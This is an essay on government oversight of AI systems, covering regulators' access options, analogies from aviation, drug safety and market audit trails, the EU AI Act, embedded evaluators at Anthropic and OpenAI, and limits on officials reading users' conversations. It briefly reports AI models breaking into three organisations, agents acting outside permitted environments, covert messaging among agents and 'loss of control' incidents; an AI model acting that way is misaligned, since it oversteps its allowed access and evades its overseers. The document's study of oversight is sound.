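Under most reporting laws, a regulator first hears about an incident from the company responsible for it. Whether officials can check that account depends on what else they are allowed to see. Their access can take five broad forms. The company can publish statistics or file a report on each serious incident. The regulator can request a sample of records, send inspectors to the company's offices, or receive a continuous feed of the company's records. The table shows how each would work for a health regulator that oversees booking assistants like the clinic's.

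| Access | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Cost | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | How many patients with urgent symptoms got routine slots | The reasons, and anything the company doesn't count | Low | Companies choose flattering measures |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in known cases | Harm that nobody noticed | Moderate, since someone must read them and follow up | Companies play down their own faults |
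| Samples on request | How often the assistant makes a common mistake | Rare harms and deleted records | Moderate, mostly for redaction and trained readers | Officials request records about people they dislike |
| Inspection on site | Switched-off filters, ignored warnings, staff practice | Whatever changes between visits | High, because few people have the skills | Officials harass a company, or go easy on a future employer |
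| Continuous feed | Sudden changes across many clinics | Harm that the feed's format has no field for | Very high, especially if it includes text | Mass surveillance, or one theft that exposes everyone |

The later rows are not always more intrusive than the earlier ones. A regulator would learn less about the patient with the lump in her neck from a daily feed of appointment counts than from a single transcript.

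Random samples work well for finding common faults, but not rare ones. If the regulator checks n randomly chosen bookings and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After checking 3,000 bookings and finding no mistakes, the regulator could therefore be fairly confident that the assistant gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. To rule out a danger that occurs in one conversation in a million with the same confidence, it would need to read about three million conversations, which would be a huge intrusion on users' privacy for little benefit.

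This calculation assumes that the company can't choose the sample. As a safeguard, the company can send the regulator a fingerprint of its complete list of record numbers before the regulator picks any at random. The company then can't remove an awkward record without changing the fingerprint, although it could have left the record off the list from the start.

### Proposals for government monitoring

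In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop propose that governments combine three kinds of information: how organisations integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. These are most useful together. If complaints about AI assistants missing symptoms double in a year, a health ministry with only incident data can't tell whether the assistants got worse or twice as many clinics installed them. Data on how many clinics use the assistants would show which, and application data could show that most of the complaints concern one vendor. The ministry could learn all this without reading any patient's messages.

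*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their safety practices, and states would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators who can contradict what companies publish. The report also supports a system for reporting harms after release, and suggests that existing regulators could often act on those reports without new powers over AI. A health regulator, for example, already knows how to recognize a dangerous delay in treatment. Whistleblower protection matters because regulators can only request records they have reason to think exist, and employees can tell them where to look.

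In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, and the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A regulator that received only the output of companies' monitoring software could therefore miss a large share of the faults that the companies know about.

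Their suggested remedy includes a report form that marks each fact as known, estimated or unknown, and links a first report to later corrections. This would make it easier for companies to report early without pretending to be certain. They acknowledge that their principles conflict, since collecting less personal data can make an incident harder to trace. They also leave open how to count a fault that recurs. If one update causes the assistants at 200 clinics to give wrong advice, a company could report one incident or 200, which would greatly change the published statistics.

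### Aviation: recorders and confessions

Airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. Nobody routinely listens to the cockpit recording, and older recorders overwrite it after two hours. After an accident, US investigators may publish the relevant parts of a transcript but not the sound. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Pilots accept being recorded partly because the law restricts when and why anyone may listen.

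Short retention periods can also deprive regulators of evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio of the event. Later that year Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners.

The flight recorder is a good model for monitoring a developer's internal AI agents, which have no privacy to protect, but a poor one for monitoring conversations with the public. After a crash, investigators know which recorder to open, but if an AI system gives a patient the wrong appointment, the patient and everyone else may never find out. Pilots are also licensed professionals who are recorded only at work, while a chatbot user may be at home.

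Aviation's other main source of safety information is voluntary reporting. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, invited pilots to report near misses. Many didn't trust the FAA because it could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing anything, and the FAA generally won't punish an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

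An engineer who discovers that he accidentally switched off a safety filter is in much the same position as those pilots, and a similar system could work well for him. It would be less useful for users, who often don't know that anything has gone wrong.

### Medicines: reports without a denominator

Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The agency receives roughly two million reports a year. But Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

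Systems that collect individual reports of side effects are best at spotting rare and strange reactions, and much worse at spotting a rise in something common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Older people often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. A chatbot that made anxious users slightly more anxious would be just as hard to find from individual complaints.

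Congress responded in 2007 by telling the FDA to search existing medical records for signs of harm. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and health providers keep their own data, run the agency's queries on it, and normally send back only totals. This is perhaps the most promising model for AI, because it lets the regulator choose the questions while patients' records stay with the insurers and providers.

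The comparison has limits. Insurers already use standard codes for drugs and diagnoses, so the FDA can count them directly. Conversations have no such codes, so a model would have to assign them, introducing the errors and biases that affect aggregate analysis. Unlike a pill, a chatbot may also change from one month to the next, so a regulator would need exact version records to compare this month's errors with last month's.

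### A daily feed of every trade

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, partly because the records were spread across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options, generally by 8 a.m. the next day.

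The first plan also included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Critics objected that this would create a huge target for hackers, and thieves had already broken into the SEC's own filing system in 2016. In 2020 the SEC dropped the Social Security numbers and full dates of birth, and in February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of most individuals. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code and ask the broker for the customer's name if they need it.

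Some investors consider even this too much. They sued in Texas in 2024, arguing that the government was searching millions of people's financial records without suspecting them of anything. Removing names only partly answers this objection, because the code still connects one person's trades. The system also costs more than $200 million a year, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing that cost.

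Removing names, the audit trail's best privacy measure, would not work for conversations, because the patient's messages could still identify her. A trade reveals little without a name because it consists of a price, a quantity and a time.

The case for a central feed is also weaker for most AI harms than for market manipulation, which can be invisible to any single exchange. One company's logs are usually enough to show that its own assistant gives bad advice. Hacking campaigns that use several developers' models are an exception. For those, developers could send a public body a narrow feed of technical details, such as stolen access keys and the addresses of attackers' servers.

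### What the European Commission can demand

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer complies, but it must state the purpose of each request. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask for access to the source code. A developer that breaks the rules or sends misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

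These powers go well beyond what most governments have, and the possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to answer accurately. But the powers focus on the model, so a test in December can show how it answers a question about a neck lump at that time, but not what an earlier version told patients in September. As adopted in 2024, this part of the Act also doesn't mention entering a company's premises, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect large online platforms.

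The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests for information, so the public may not learn which developers have received one or how they responded. Confidentiality makes sense during an investigation, but the Commission could publish a yearly count of its requests without endangering any investigation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the United States, the closest thing to on-site inspection is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, leading developers signed an accord at the White House that does not have the force of law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic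 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend more on the company than on the model. For example, an evaluator with access only to the final model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in the idea, because it tests models for covert misbehaviour and wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

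Progress since then has been uneven. By 15 October Anthropic had started to give METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. But Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. It also reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

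OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises their tasks and conditions.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
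| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. The restrictions on Apollo's staff support his conclusion. They may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it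 won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on messages could hide important evidence. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board, and people on call advised against stopping the test. An evaluator who could read only approved records and interview only approved staff might well have missed both.

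Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that a gap exists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

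OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may reveal a great deal about rogue agents but probably very little about how ChatGPT responds to a frightened patient. Evaluators also cannot fine a company or order it to change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

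### What Congress asked for and did not get

Representative Greg Casar's exchange with Anthropic shows what a legislator can get from a developer without legal powers. On 10 August, Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to the company about the three break-ins by Claude models. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), asked Anthropic to release the logs publicly and answer 17 questions within two weeks. Anthropic replied on time, but Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs or fully answer most of the questions.

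| What the letter requested | What Casar says he received |
|---|---|
| Public release of the logs | No logs |
| How often in the past year internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment | No answer |
| Which internal systems a compromised model could reach | No answer |
| Task prompts and reasoning traces, or a detailed description of the traces | No full answer |
| Tests of whether the models really believed they were in a simulation | A description of follow-up experiments, with very little about their results |

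Anthropic had a fair reason to hesitate over the first item, because public logs could expose weaknesses in the three organisations its models had broken into and give attackers an example to copy. It could have avoided much of that risk by offering to show the logs to congressional staff in confidence.

The second item is harder to refuse because Casar was asking for a number, the least intrusive kind of information in the first table. Congress could have learned from it whether the three incidents were exceptional, without learning who the victims were or how the attacks worked. Anthropic may not have known the number, since its monitoring did not cover every employee or system, but that would have been worth telling Congress too.

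Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. OpenAI had published a full technical report but did not release its logs either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar gave both companies until 15 September to do better.

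*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that only the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could bring the chief executives to testify under oath. Senator Josh Hawley had a stronger position than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and demanded documents by 1 October, according to *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (Business Standard, 2026).

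Law enforcement has more leverage than either. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the industry, can ask a court to enforce its demands for documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI can contest that figure in court, but it is much like the number Casar had requested from Anthropic, and the public learned of it through a lawsuit rather than a routine report.

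### Should officials read individual conversations?

Supporters of state access can argue that the public has often had to rely on a company's own account. In September, ten House members from both parties warned against depending on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Statistics and inspections don't fully remove that reliance, because some disputes are about what a chatbot told one person. If a user dies after taking a chatbot's medical advice, an official who can't read the conversation has to choose between the family's version and the company's.

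The best argument against letting regulators see users' conversations is the risk of political misuse. In 1972 a White House aide, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service a list of people who had supported President Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. The official refused, and Congress later tightened the secrecy of tax returns. A list of people who had asked chatbots about abortion, immigration or joining a protest would be far more revealing than a tax return, and a future official might agree to a similar request.

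Governments also get into disputes with the companies they oversee. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and members of both parties asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). The restrictions followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the company. Neither case shows that officials misused records, and the administration may have had good reasons for its restrictions. But a company that fears retaliation might hand over its users' conversations more readily than the law requires.

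Officials are no better than companies at keeping secrets. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into American phone companies and reportedly got into the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Independent evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

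Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can make users' loss of privacy pointless, because officials who read their conversations may still do nothing. Unlike other objections, this one doesn't imply that access becomes more dangerous to users. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, the FAA had excellent records, and its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in a second crash five months after the first.

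These arguments mostly concern different records. The public depends most on developers for information about the developers themselves, such as which filters were running, what reviewers decided and what internal agents did. Officials can usually examine those records without reading users' conversations, which are the records they need least often and the most dangerous if misused for political ends. Regulators can therefore have broad access to records of a developer's conduct and narrow access to users' conversations without losing much of their ability to investigate.

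A complaint makes access to a conversation easier to justify. If the patient asks the regulator to investigate her booking, she can agree to let it read her messages, and the clinic can no longer cite her privacy as a reason to withhold them. The rejected tenants don't know they have grounds to complain, so the regulator would have to examine the agency's rejections on its own initiative.

### Limits on the regulator

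A purpose restriction would stop officials from using a record for anything except the investigation that justified opening it. Without one, immigration officers might read a patient's conversation that the health regulator had obtained. The rule should have a narrow exception for immediate danger to life, since an official who reads a credible plan for a shooting can't reasonably ignore it. A broad exception for "serious crime" would be riskier, because legislators can keep adding offenses to that category.

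Someone outside the regulator should also approve each request for identifiable conversations. Britain's most intrusive surveillance warrants need approval from both a minister and a judge, an arrangement known as the "double lock". A similar rule could require a regulator to get a judge's approval before opening a named user's record, but not before inspecting a developer's filter settings. With a sealed log, a second key holder could enforce this rule by withholding their key until the judge approves.

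Judges may approve nearly everything if they hear only from the official who wants the record. They would decide better if a lawyer argued for the absent user, particularly when a request covers many people.

Access logs let someone catch misuse afterwards. According to a US court opinion released in 2023, FBI staff improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing. Justice Department reviewers could find these searches because the system had recorded them.

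The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to deliberately choose to include this database in a search. Its searches for Americans' information fell from about three million in 2021 to about 120,000 in 2022. One unusually large hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 figure, but the new default probably caused much of the remaining drop. This suggests that a regulator's software should also require staff to take a separate, deliberate step and give a written reason before opening a conversation.

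People should normally find out when officials have read their conversations. American law requires a judge to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of the order's end, although the judge can postpone the notice. The same rule could work here, since the delay protects the investigation and the notice lets the user complain. But for temporary chats and anonymous accounts, a company would need to keep contact details for people who had tried not to leave any. Notifying those users inside the service would be better than storing their contact details.

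The regulator also needs an overseer with the power to read its access logs without asking permission. In Britain, an independent commissioner inspects the agencies that use surveillance powers and publishes an annual report, and a separate tribunal hears complaints. An AI regulator could publish how many conversations it opened, how many people they concerned, and how many of the conversations led to a finding against a company. If it opened 10,000 conversations in a year and found three violations, legislators would have good reason to ask why officials had opened them.
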